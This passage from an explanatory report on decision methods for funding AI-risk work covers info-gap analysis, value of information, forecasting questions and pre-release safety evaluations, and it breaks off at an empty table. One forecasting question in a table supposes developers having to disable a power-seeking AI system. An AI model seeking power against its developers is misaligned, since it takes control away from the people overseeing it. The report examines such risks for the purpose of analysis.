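The cap has both the best and the worst result in the table. If each rule is judged by its least favourable version, the pause with safety research is the most robust. Gan also finds that rules that delay development late in the process help if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if the danger continues afterwards. Minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because they then only lengthen the time that people are exposed to dangerous systems.

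This is scenario discovery by hand, on ten cases instead of thousands. A full RDM study would vary many assumptions together, use an algorithm to find the failures, and redesign the rules in response. It would also need separate results for each version, because you can't calculate regret from the ranges in the table.

### What a model of AI development has to assume

Any such model needs assumptions about how AI progresses. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, requires users to specify how investment, better hardware and better software translate into automation, and how quickly tasks become automatable. Gan adds that AI speeds up AI research, with the most advanced system making this research ten times as fast for the same computing power.

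There is much less evidence for assumptions about danger. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, and fits the productivity of safety research to the group's views. An RDM study could test a wide range of values for both, but without data to limit those ranges, it might find that no policy works across all of them.

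The model must also describe how companies and governments respond to one another. Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a companion model in which laboratories race for a prize, and the probability of catastrophe is again 75%. Removing the race lowers it to 12%. If the laboratories instead agree on the best common limit that delays development by no more than 12 months, it falls only to 47%. An analyst who left out the race could badly misjudge how much a rule for one laboratory would achieve.

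Enforcement is a further complication because regulators may find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. Someone also has to decide whether to report lost services and lives at risk separately, as Gan does with services and catastrophe, or combine them into one score.

Running more futures does not correct an assumption that they all share. The proposal for an open-source model raises a related danger, that several organisations might build their strategies on the same software and then fail together. Building a few models with different structures, some with a race and some without, would protect against this better than running one model ten thousand more times.

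## Measuring how much error a choice can tolerate: info-gap analysis

The funder had to limit the range of futures before testing the two grants across them, for example by assuming that the threat's probability lay between 5% and 80%. Info-gap analysis is for people who can't set such limits. They start from their best estimate and calculate how wrong it could be before each option falls short of what they need.

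Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis. An info-gap is the difference between what someone knows and what they would need to know to make a responsible decision. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Managing innovation dilemmas*, is concerned with problems that have "no known worst case", where something worse than anyone has thought of could always happen.

### Three inputs and two measures

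An analyst needs three inputs: a model that gives each option's result, a best estimate of whatever is uncertain, and the minimum acceptable result, r. The analyst then builds ranges around the estimate that allow for larger and larger errors, h. When h is 0, the range contains only the estimate, and each larger range includes all the smaller ones. The ranges resemble Hill's nested sets of probabilities, except that the analyst doesn't have to say how confident they are in any of them.

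An option's robustness is

the largest h at which its worst result within the range is still at least r.

Ben-Haim has a matching measure for good surprises. If w is a windfall, meaning a result better than the estimate predicts, an option's opportuneness is

the smallest h at which its best result within the range is at least w.

High robustness is good because the option can withstand a large error. For opportuneness, a low number is better because even a small error could bring the windfall.

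*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) applies both measures to a problem based on a contaminated site at Los Alamos National Laboratory, above an aquifer that supplies drinking water. The decision was how much of the contaminant to remove from the soil. Removal is expensive and can expose workers, but nobody knows how quickly rain and snowmelt will carry the rest down to the aquifer. Robustness was the largest proportional error in the estimated flow that would still leave the water within the legal limit. Opportuneness was the smallest error that could allow the water to meet a stricter health standard. The ranges included flows with one enormous surge or many small ones, so the analysts didn't have to judge which was more likely.

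### The two grants at different requirements

The funder's best estimate is that the threat has a 40% chance of being real. If that could be wrong by h in either direction, the targeted programme's lowest expected value is 100 × (0.4 − h). This is at least r as long as h is no more than

0.4 − r/100,

which is the programme's robustness. The evaluation team produces 30 units whether or not the threat is real, so it tolerates any error if r is 30 or less, and fails outright if r is higher.

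| Required benefit, r | Error the targeted programme tolerates | Error the evaluation team tolerates | More robust grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | Any | Evaluation team |
| 20 | 0.2 | Any | Evaluation team |
| 30 | 0.1 | Any | Evaluation team |
| 35 | 0.05 | Fails | Targeted programme |
| 40 | 0 | Fails | Targeted programme |
| 45 | Fails | Fails | Neither |

The ranking reverses at 30 units, so the funder has to decide how much benefit it requires rather than how likely the threat is. If 30 units is enough, it should fund the evaluation team. If it needs 35, only the targeted programme can provide that much, and even that programme will fall short if the threat's probability is slightly below 35%.

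The programme's column has two features that Ben-Haim considers universal: stricter requirements leave less room for error, and requiring the full result that the estimate predicts, here 40 units, leaves none. Ben-Haim concludes that predicted results are a poor basis for choosing. The evaluation team is an exception, because its predicted 30 units don't depend on the estimate. Predictions can also rank options correctly. If two options lose value equally fast as the error grows, the one with the better prediction is more robust at every requirement.

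The targeted programme is better on opportuneness because it could produce a windfall of 60 units if the estimate were too low by 0.2, while the evaluation team can never produce more than 30. A chapter in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* notes that designers usually care more about robustness but can use opportuneness to break a tie.

Suppose the funder requires 20 units and can split the money, with returns still linear. It can give the programme up to a third of the money and still be sure of 20 units even if there is no threat. All these splits tolerate any error, so they tie with funding only the evaluation team. But a one-third split would produce 35 units if the threat's probability turned out to be 45%, an error of only 0.05. The funder therefore has a reason to prefer that split.

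### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim calls the choice between a promising but poorly understood option and a familiar one an innovation dilemma. Ben-Haim's *What Strategic Planners Need to Know in the Age of Uncertainty* gives the example of a poor farming region that needs 1,171 kilograms of wheat per hectare to survive. Traditional farming has a well-established 95% chance of producing that much, or about one failure every 20 years. New crops, irrigation and machinery have an estimated 99.67% chance, or one failure every 303 years, but nobody knows how often they would lead to a very bad harvest.

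The two kinds of farming compare in the same way as the two grants. Traditional farming tolerates any error in the estimates if a 95% chance of survival is enough, and fails if the region requires more. The new methods can meet a stricter requirement, but they tolerate less error as the requirement approaches 99.67%. Ben-Haim would have the region set its requirement and then choose whichever option tolerates more error at that level. The requirement matters a great deal because, by the best estimate, keeping the traditional methods would lead to about 15 times as many famines as switching to the new ones.

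Both options can be uncertain. Ben-Haim's *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (2016) gives the example of a designer who has to drill a hole in a metal plate, which concentrates stress around the hole's edge. An unpolished hole should be perfectly round, with a predicted stress factor of 2.0, but drilling may leave fine blemishes that raise the stress. Polishing removes the blemishes but makes the hole slightly uneven, so the predicted factor is 2.9. The two designs are equally robust if the highest acceptable factor is 3.3. The designer should leave the hole unpolished if the limit is lower than that and polish it if the limit is higher.

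Ben-Haim also points out that the more robust option is often more likely to meet the requirement, so a person can choose the option with the best chance of success without knowing that chance. This is true of the original two grants. If the requirement is 30 units or less, the evaluation team is certain to meet it, and if it is more than 30, only the targeted programme has any chance of doing so.

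### Starting from an estimate nobody trusts

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap analysis since 2006. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Sniedovich calls it a "voodoo decision theory" because it measures robustness outwards from a best estimate, yet people use it when that estimate may be little more than a guess. If the estimate is a guess, the truth isn't especially likely to be nearby, and an option's performance near the estimate may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Sniedovich compares this to hunting for treasure around Melbourne when it could be anywhere in Australia.

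The calculation also ignores everything beyond the nearest failure. Two options that first fail at the same distance from the estimate are equally robust, even if one fails almost everywhere beyond that point and the other succeeds almost everywhere. An option's robustness also stays the same if the set of possible futures turns out to be far larger than anyone thought.

This criticism has little force against the original two-grant comparison. If the funder's best estimate were 60% instead of 40%, the targeted programme would tolerate a larger error at each requirement, but the ranking would still reverse at 30 units, as it would for any estimate above 30%.

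The estimate matters much more when one option fails if the threat's probability is too low and the other fails if it is too high. Suppose the funder requires 35 units and must choose between the targeted programme and a grant that produces 100 units if the threat is not real and nothing if it is. The programme meets the requirement if the threat's probability is at least 35%, and the other grant meets it if that probability is at most 65%.

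| Best estimate | Error the targeted programme tolerates | Error the other grant tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Which grant is more robust depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 50%, and so does which grant has the higher expected value. A funder who doesn't trust the 40% estimate enough to choose by expected value therefore has no better reason to trust the info-gap ranking.

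Ben-Haim answers doubts about an estimate by saying that an analyst can calculate how much error an option tolerates without knowing how large the error is. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why tolerating errors around a very poor estimate is a good reason to choose an option. Some other users of the method have tried to explain this. In a 2010 paper on floods, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Hine and Hall's "main assumption" is that the uncertain quantity will cluster to some extent around the central estimate. That would justify starting from the estimate, but it is a claim about likelihood. Sniedovich objects that Ben-Haim's theory, which is supposed to work without such claims, doesn't include it.

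### Whether info-gap is the worst-case rule in disguise

Sniedovich's other main criticism is that the method isn't new, because it is a form of the worst-case, or maximin, rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s. In Sniedovich's proof, the decision-maker chooses an option and a margin of error together. The pair's score equals the margin if the option meets the requirement everywhere within it, and 0 otherwise. If the requirement is 20 units, the targeted programme scores 0.2 with a margin of 0.2, but 0 with a margin of 0.21. Choosing the pair with the highest worst-case score always gives the same answer as info-gap analysis.

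Sniedovich adds that engineers already called this kind of measure the "stability radius". *Lost in Projection*, a paper on climate risk assessments, uses a similar term to describe info-gap analysis.

Ben-Haim replies that the two methods require different information and can lead to different choices. An analyst has to know how large the error could be to find a worst case, but only needs to know what result is required to use info-gap analysis. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* makes the practical argument that when people understand even typical outcomes poorly, they can seldom identify the worst one, but policymakers can still state which outcomes they would accept.

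The two grants illustrate Ben-Haim's point. With a probability range of 20 to 60%, the worst-case rule selected the evaluation team. But a funder that requires 35 units and uses info-gap analysis would choose the programme, even if it agreed that the probability could be as low as 20%.

Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right, because they are discussing different worst cases. Sniedovich applies the maximin rule to a new score based on margins of error, while Ben-Haim compares info-gap analysis with the maximin rule applied to the original results. Sniedovich's proof shows that the mathematics is not new, but not that a funder using the ordinary worst-case rule would choose the same grant.

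### When the two rules agree

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) shows when the two rules lead to the same choice without changing the score. They do so if the requirement equals the best result that any option can guarantee over a given range, and any wider range would worsen that guaranteed result. For example, over a range of 35 to 45%, the targeted programme guarantees 35 units and the evaluation team 30. The worst-case rule selects the programme for that range, and so does info-gap analysis with a requirement of 35. The rules disagreed in the previous example because no grant can guarantee 35 units over a range of 20 to 60%.

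Outside these conditions, either rule can rank two options equally when one is clearly better. Suppose one option causes no loss until the error exceeds 1, and another causes none until it exceeds 2. If the worst-case rule considers errors only up to 1, the options tie, although the second is clearly safer. Info-gap analysis selects the second. But if the losses from two options both jump past the acceptable limit at the same error, the options tie under info-gap analysis, even if one always causes a smaller loss.

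In Troffaes and Gosling's main example, officials must decide how many animals in an imported herd of 250 to test for a dangerous disease. Testing m animals costs 1,000 × (m − 1)², so testing ten costs 81,000. A positive test means destroying the herd, at a cost of 100,000, while letting an infected animal through costs 10 million. Officials know only that the probability of an animal being infected is very small, so the ranges run from zero up to h.

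| Highest acceptable expected cost | Animals to test | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

Officials who can accept a higher expected cost can protect against a higher infection rate by testing more animals. Starting from an estimate near zero does little harm here because more infection always makes the result worse, however many animals they test.

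Troffaes and Gosling also prove that under fairly general conditions, every info-gap choice is maximal, meaning that no other option is better at every probability in the range. If the infection probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.148%, testing any number of animals from one to ten is maximal. Info-gap analysis selects ten, the most cautious of these, based on the cost that officials are willing to accept rather than any further evidence about the disease.

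The researchers also tried an ordinary probabilistic analysis. With an average infection probability of 0.16%, testing ten animals was again the best choice, at an expected cost of about 3 million. This didn't surprise them, since the two analyses assumed a similar degree of uncertainty.

### Info-gap and robust decision making on climate policy

Supporters of info-gap analysis and RDM have tried both methods on the same problem. In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) used them to compare paths for greenhouse gas emissions. Jim Hall had used info-gap analysis in earlier work. According to Sniedovich's review of a 2011 draft, the researchers tested four strategies in 2,662 futures. Their model of the economy and climate included a possible costly collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold. They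 also accounted for the possibility that people might learn about such thresholds over time.

The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that they differ in the order of the analysis, in how they treat losses and gains, and in how they use imprecise information about probabilities. An info-gap analyst starts from an estimate and works outwards, while an RDM analyst starts from a wide set of futures. Info-gap analysis has a separate measure for gains, called opportuneness. RDM studies often use regret, which counts a missed gain as a loss.

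How a method treats gains can change the decision. In the original two-grant example, a funder who requires 20 units would choose the evaluation team under info-gap analysis, but would choose the targeted programme if they were minimising their largest regret.

Sniedovich fairly objects that with only 2,662 futures, a computer could easily have tested every strategy in every future, so the researchers had no need to measure robustness around an estimate. The methods made similar recommendations, which suggests that starting from an estimate did little harm in this study, but four strategies for one problem are too few to show that the methods usually agree.

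### When the method helps a funder

Info-gap analysis is most useful when both the requirement and the estimate have some independent basis. *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems* (Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi, 2019) reviews many such cases. For example, an electricity retailer buys power at changing prices and sells it at a fixed price. The retailer can forecast prices from market data and knows how much money it can afford to lose, so it can calculate how far prices could rise above the forecast before its losses exceed that amount.

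A funder may have no such requirement. In the two-grant example, raising r from 30 to 31 units switches the choice from a grant sure to produce 30 units to one that falls short whenever the threat's probability is below 31%. The switch makes sense if 30 units would be useless, for instance because a defence only works above a certain size. If each unit is worth about as much as the last, the funder has no reason to treat 30 units as a failure and 31 as a success.

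The way analysts measure error can also affect the ranking. Suppose another programme has an estimated 80% chance of producing 50 units, giving it the same expected value as the targeted programme, 40 units. If the funder requires an expected value of at least 20 units, the new programme's probability can fall by 40 percentage points, compared with 20 for the targeted programme. But each probability can fall by half, so in proportional terms the programmes are equally robust. Info-gap analysis doesn't determine which measure is right, so the funder has to decide.

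Ben-Haim also applies the method without numbers, by judging qualities such as flexibility, backup options and margin of safety. In an example about the American decision whether to invade Iraq, Ben-Haim assumes that not going to war had the lower estimated cost but rates war as more robust to surprises, so a policymaker who could accept higher costs would prefer war. Ben-Haim presents this as a speculative exercise, not a reconstruction of history. The conclusion depends heavily on the ratings, since anyone who expected more surprises from an occupation than from continued diplomacy could reverse them and conclude against war.

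A tolerance of 0.2 is of little use to a funder until the funder considers how wrong its estimate could be. The targeted programme can meet a requirement of 20 units as long as the threat's probability is at least 20%, the bottom of the funder's moderate-confidence range. But relying on that range puts limits on the error, and with those limits the funder could have used the worst-case rule from the start.

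A funder with no such limits can at least repeat the analysis from several estimates, as it would with priors. If the ranking changes, as it does between 40 and 60% for the two grants that fail in opposite directions, the funder needs better evidence about the threat.

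## Deciding whether more research is worth its cost

Better evidence about the threat will improve the funder's decision only if some result would lead it to choose a different grant. Decision analysts use this idea to estimate, before any research is done, how much the results can be expected to improve the decision. They call this expected improvement the value of information. The funder can compare it with the research's cost and the delay it would cause.

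### Pricing perfect and imperfect studies

Suppose the funder could learn for certain whether the threat is real before choosing a grant. Let V(a, s) be the result of option a if s is the true state of the world, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. The expected value of perfect information is

E[max V(a, s)] − max E[V(a, s)],

where each maximum is over the available options. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth and then picks the best option. The second is the expected value of the best option today.

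In the two-grant example, a funder who knew the truth would choose the targeted programme if the threat were real and the evaluation team if it were not. If the threat has a 40% probability of being real, choosing with that knowledge is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58 units on average, compared with 40 for choosing the programme now. Perfect information is therefore worth 18 units. No study of the threat can be worth more than that, so the funder can reject any study that costs more without looking at its design.

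Real studies make mistakes. If y is the study's result, the value of imperfect information is

E[max E[V(a, s) given y]] − max E[V(a, s)].

Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether or not the threat is real. The funder can use Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe after each result.

| Result | Chance of this result | Updated probability that the threat is real | Better grant | Expected value |
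|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 44% | 73% | Targeted programme | 72.7 |
| Negative | 56% | 14% | Evaluation team | 30 |

The average is 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 30 = 48.8 units, so the study is worth 8.8. A study that is right less than about 61% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a negative result would leave the threat's probability above the break-even point of 30%, and the funder would choose the programme whatever the result. Above 61%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.46 units to the study's value.

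Waiting for results also reduces payoffs. If the delay shrinks every payoff by the same proportion, the study stops being worthwhile once the loss passes about 18% (8.8 ÷ 48.8). Paying for the study out of the grant budget has the same effect if returns are linear. The two losses compound, so a study that uses 10% of the budget and causes a 10% loss through delay leaves 48.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 39.5 units, slightly less than the 40 from choosing now.

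The funder can also compare research topics. Suppose the programme is equally likely to produce 60 or 140 units against a real threat. Learning which figure is right would raise the expected value from 40 to 43 units, because the funder would switch to the evaluation team if the figure were 60. The gain is only 3 units, so research on the threat is the better use of money here.

### Research when the probability is vague

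These prices all depend on the 40% estimate, which the funder doesn't fully trust. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Probability that the threat is real | Better grant now | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% accurate study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Evaluation team | 3.5 | 0 |
| 20% | Evaluation team | 14 | 6.4 |
| 30% | Tie | 21 | 12.6 |
| 40% | Targeted programme | 18 | 8.8 |
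| 60% | Targeted programme | 12 | 1.2 |
| 80% | Targeted programme | 6 | 0 |

Which grant is better varies across the moderate-confidence range of 20 to 60%, but perfect information is worth between 12 and 21 units throughout. If it cost 10 units, the funder could be confident that it was worth buying without knowing which grant to choose. The case for research can therefore be firmer than the case for either grant. The case for research is weaker over the high-confidence range of 5 to 80%, where perfect information may be worth as little as 3.5 units.

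An imperfect study is worth even less. The 80% accurate study might be worth only 1.2 units in the moderate-confidence range, and it is worth nothing if the threat's probability is below about 10% or above about 63%. A funder who relies on the figures for perfect information could easily overpay for a real study.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that the value of perfect information is lowest at an extreme of the set of probabilities, so an analyst can find the minimum by checking only the extremes. The maximum may lie in between, often where two options tie, as it does at 30% here. The value of an imperfect study doesn't always follow this pattern, so the analyst may have to search the whole set.

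Iskandar applies this to a published model of a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Twelve combinations of evidence on the treatment's effect, the underlying risks and mortality are all defensible, and so are mixtures of them. Under the standard combination, the treatment is better than ordinary care, and perfect information is worth about £329 per patient. Across the whole set, the value of perfect information ranges from £84 to £514 per patient, and ordinary care is better under some combinations. If research is worthwhile whenever perfect information is worth at least £50 per patient, it is worthwhile under every combination, even though the best treatment is in doubt. If the threshold is £250, whether research is worthwhile depends on which evidence one accepts.

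This range shows how the usual calculation varies, but it doesn't show what information is worth to someone who follows the worst-case rule. For probabilities from 20 to 60%, a funder who follows that rule is now guaranteed an expected value of at least 30 units. With perfect information, the lowest expected value is 44 units, at a probability of 20%, so the information raises the guaranteed expected value by 14 units.

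Iskandar shows that the gain under the worst-case rule can even exceed every value in the usual range. Suppose the funder must give a whole grant to either the targeted programme or one that produces 100 units only if the threat is not real. For probabilities from 20 to 60%, perfect information is worth 20 to 50 units under the usual calculation. Under the worst-case rule it is worth 60, because the best guarantee rises from 40 to 100. If the funder could split the money equally, it could guarantee 50 units without any research, and perfect information would be worth only 50. An analyst needs to know both the funder's rule and whether it can divide its money before estimating what a study is worth.

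### Good's theorem and its conditions

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it whenever the information might lead to a better choice. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had produced earlier versions of this result.

The two grants show why this is true. The targeted programme is worth 72.7 units after a positive result from the 80% accurate study and 14.3 after a negative one, for a probability-weighted average of 40. The evaluation team is worth 30 either way. A funder who chooses now must take the same grant in both cases, so it can average at most 40. A funder who waits can take the better grant in each case and average 48.8. Waiting can't have a lower average, because the funder could always pick the same grant after both results.

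The theorem is about averages, so a funder can still be unlucky. There is an 8% chance that the threat is real and the study misses it, in which case the funder switches to the evaluation team and loses 70 units.

Good's theorem holds only if the person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected value, the same options remain open with the same results in each state, and seeking the information does not affect the thing in question. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes several cases where the theorem fails. In one, a reader can find out for free who the villain of a crime novel is, but knowing this would make the book less enjoyable to read.

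In a stranger example, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and puts $1 in that box. If you choose without evidence, you can expect to get the dollar. Someone then offers you a 90% reliable note about which box holds the dollar. If you read the note, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to $0.90, so you do better not to read it. (This assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects.)

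### When learning makes beliefs vaguer

Good assumed that people have precise probabilities. If they have sets of probabilities instead, new evidence can make a precise belief vague, an effect philosophers call dilation. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give an example with two urns that each hold ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone flips a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it.

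The probability of black is exactly 50%, so a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white is worth 1 on average. Now suppose you learn which urn it is. That urn might contain only black marbles, only white ones or any mixture, so your probability of black widens to anything from 0 to 100%. The bet's expected value could be anywhere from −1 to 3. Under the worst-case rule, you would turn it down and get nothing. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

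The funder could face the same problem. Suppose it is sure that the threat's probability is 40%, and a free study would reveal which of two equally likely training methods AI companies are using. The funder doesn't know which method creates the threat. Under the first method, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, and under the second, it is 80% minus that figure. Whichever method the study identifies, the funder's probability widens from 40% to a range of 0 to 80%. Under the worst-case rule, the funder then switches from the programme, worth 40 units, to the evaluation team, worth 30, which leaves it 10 units worse off by its original estimate.

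It seems irrational to pay to stay ignorant, so defenders of precise probabilities can use the urns to argue against sets of probabilities. In response, Bradley and Steele examine the more permissive rule behind Hill's incomplete preferences, which excludes an option only if another is better at every probability in the set. This rule sometimes permits people to pay to avoid free evidence, but Bradley and Steele prove that it never requires them to. They argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better, and that people should accept this weaker standard. The worst-case rule can require such payments, so their argument doesn't defend it.

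One reply is that the funder could ignore the study. Iskandar proves that free information never has a negative value under the worst-case rule if the person can choose a complete plan in advance, including one to do the same thing whatever the result. In the training-method example, a plan to fund the programme whatever the study finds is worth 40 units at every probability in the set. Bradley and Steele would answer that people can't assume they will follow the plan. Once the funder sees a range of 0 to 80%, it has a reason to switch under the worst-case rule. They compare this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would not resist the sirens.

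Before a study starts, a funder who uses the worst-case rule therefore has good reason to write down which grant each result would lead to, and to make that plan hard to abandon. An organisation that has to respond to every new finding can't protect itself this way.

### Why useful evidence can fail to help

Even with precise probabilities, people often don't use evidence as well as Good's theorem assumes, and one possible reason is that they don't trust it. If the funder's board believes that the 80% accurate study is right only 60% of the time, a negative result will lower its estimate from 40% to only about 31%, and it will fund the programme anyway. The study is then worth nothing to this board, however accurate it is. Paying a second team to check the methods may do more good than paying for a larger study.

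People can also trust evidence too much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some information and receives a recommendation from an AI system that draws partly on the same information. If the person treats the two as independent, they count the shared evidence twice. Amin and colleagues prove that an informative recommendation can then make decisions worse, especially when the overlap is large and the AI system is weak. They cite earlier research in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

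The funder could make the same mistake with written reports. Suppose three reports all rely on one experiment that is right 55% of the time. If the experiment finds no threat, the funder should lower its estimate to 35% and still choose the programme. If the funder counts the reports as three independent findings, it will lower its estimate to 27% and choose the evaluation team instead. Before reading the reports, the funder should expect to lose 2.7 units on average by making this mistake.

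Some research changes the problem it investigates. An experiment on whether an AI system can help people make a dangerous pathogen may produce instructions that someone could steal. Publishing a new method of attack may help defenders, attackers or both. The funder should subtract both the expected harm and the price of the research from the value of the information. A private study may therefore be worth doing even when a public one is not, though outsiders will find the private one harder to trust.

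The formulas can also undervalue research, because the funder can only include results it has thought of. An exploratory study might reveal a third grant that is better than both existing ones, or inform many later decisions. These are good reasons to pay more than the formulas suggest, but they apply to almost any study, so they don't help much in choosing between studies.

### Scoring questions about AI risk

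The Forecasting Research Institute has used a related idea to find informative questions about AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a fall in population below 5,000) by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change that estimate. They usually arranged these events in sequence as a "tree". The researchers turned the events into 75 precise forecasting questions.

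Eight superforecasters spent roughly a minute judging each of the 75 questions. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, chosen partly using those judgements. For every question, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. Eleven experts answered some of the same questions. The eight superforecasters had already debated the subject at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that exercise, which brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the subject.

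McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the person could expect the answer to remove. A question about an event that would transform someone's view gets a low score if they think the event will almost certainly not happen. These five questions scored highest based on the superforecasters' responses.

| Event | Deadline | Average score |
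|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely, using their money or the like | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI system, at a cost of over $5 million | 2050 | 1.59% |
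| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

The researchers also tested ten popular AI questions from public forecasting platforms, and the best scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. This comparison favours the interview questions, because the platform questions weren't designed to change anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Still, it suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how much people would learn from the answer.

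The ranking is less reliable. Each score comes from only a few people, so one extreme answer can dominate the average. The question about AI systems restricting people's rights scored high partly because of one respondent. The quick filter also worked badly for experts. They ranked a question about AI systems making purchases on their own second among the 2030 questions, although the researchers had picked it at random from those that did poorly in the filter.

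Experts and superforecasters also started with very different average estimates of the probability of extinction, about 17% and 0.25% respectively. If AI systems did restrict people's rights on the scale described, the superforecasters would multiply their estimates by about 13 on average, and the experts by about 1.9. This would narrow the proportional gap between the groups but leave most of it.

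### Moving a forecast without changing a decision

A question's score measures how much the answer would change someone's beliefs, not how much it would improve a decision. Suppose the funder, whose estimate is still 40%, can commission one of two studies. The first has a 15% chance of raising the estimate to 90%, and will otherwise lower it to 31%. The second has a 75% chance of raising the estimate to 45%, and will otherwise lower it to 25%.

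The first study removes about 15% of the uncertainty and the second about 2%. But the first would not help the funder choose between the grants, because the programme is better at both 90% and 31%. The second is worth 1.25 units, because the funder would switch to the evaluation team at 25%.

McCaslin and colleagues want their questions to inform policy, and they recommend choosing a final outcome that is highly relevant to present decisions. Their scores work well as a first filter, since an answer that wouldn't change a forecast can't change a decision that depends on that forecast. The scores are less useful for ranking the questions that pass, and they don't reflect when the answer arrives. Someone deciding on a grant this year gets little help from an event that may not happen until 2050, although an earlier warning sign might help a great deal.

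Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because a figure such as "a 20% chance" doesn't show whether a particular action would change that chance. They think this is partly why decision-makers have underused forecasts. To choose between the two grants, the funder needs to know both how likely the threat is and how much each grant would reduce the harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued in this direction. *About FRI* lists among its work "conditional policy forecasts", which aim to identify the most promising policies on global problems. McCaslin and colleagues had proposed a similar next step, in which experts and forecasters would predict how much various policies reduce risk and what they cost. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the original questions to the public on its forecasting platform. With more participants, the scores would depend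 less on one or two people, but they still would not estimate what the answers are worth to a funder.

### Whether a safety evaluation could change a release

The same reasoning applies to testing AI systems before release. Suppose a company gains 10 units from releasing a safe model and loses 190 from releasing a dangerous one. Releasing the model is better than holding it back if the chance that it is dangerous is below 5%. An evaluation flags 90% of dangerous models and mistakenly flags 10% of safe ones.

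If the company starts with a 2% probability that the model is dangerous, a flag raises it to about 16%, and the company should hold the model back. The evaluation is then worth about 2.4 units. If the company starts at 0.4%, a flag raises the probability only to about 3.5%, and the company will release the model anyway, so the same evaluation is worth nothing to it. Paying to run it again on the same kind of model may not help unless the new test has a lower error rate.

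The evaluation could still matter to a regulator. Suppose the regulator counts harm to the public that the company ignores, and so treats releasing a dangerous model as a loss of 1,990 units instead of 190. The regulator's break-even probability is then 0.5%. Starting from the same 0.4% probability, it would allow an untested model but block a flagged one, and the evaluation would be worth about 6.2 units. An evaluation that can't change a company's decision may therefore be worth funding if someone else can act on it.

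Anyone who commissions an evaluation can check this beforehand by asking which result would stop or delay the release, how likely that result is, and whether the person who receives it will have the authority and time to act. If the company has already promised customers a launch date, or the results will arrive after launch, there might be no result that would stop the release. The evaluation could still justify withdrawing the model or adding safeguards later, but the funder should then judge its value by those decisions. Developers may also be more careful from the start if they expect a test, whatever the result.

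A funder should ask the same questions about its own grants. If it commissions a study of the threat after promising the money to the targeted programme, the study can't improve that grant, however accurate it is. The study could still be worth paying for if the funder will soon decide whether to renew the grant, or if other funders are waiting for the answer.

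## Acting now, waiting, or acting on a later signal

A funder that has picked the better grant still has to decide when to commit to it. It could sign a contract now, wait until it knows more, or decide today which later event would make it act. Timing is a separate choice because some commitments are harder to undo than others.

### What an irreversible step costs

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to preserve or develop a piece of wild land. A society that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, after learning more about what each use is worth, but it can't reverse development. Arrow and Fisher showed that the expected benefit of development should be reduced to reflect the options it destroys, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The value of keeping such choices open is called option value.

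The same reasoning can reverse the choice in the two-grant example. Suppose each grant delivers half its benefits in each of two years, and the funder will learn after the first year whether the threat is real. The funder currently puts the probability that it is real at 40%. The targeted programme normally requires a two-year contract, but the evaluation team accepts one year at a time.

| Plan | First year | Second year | Total expected value |
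|---|---|---|---|
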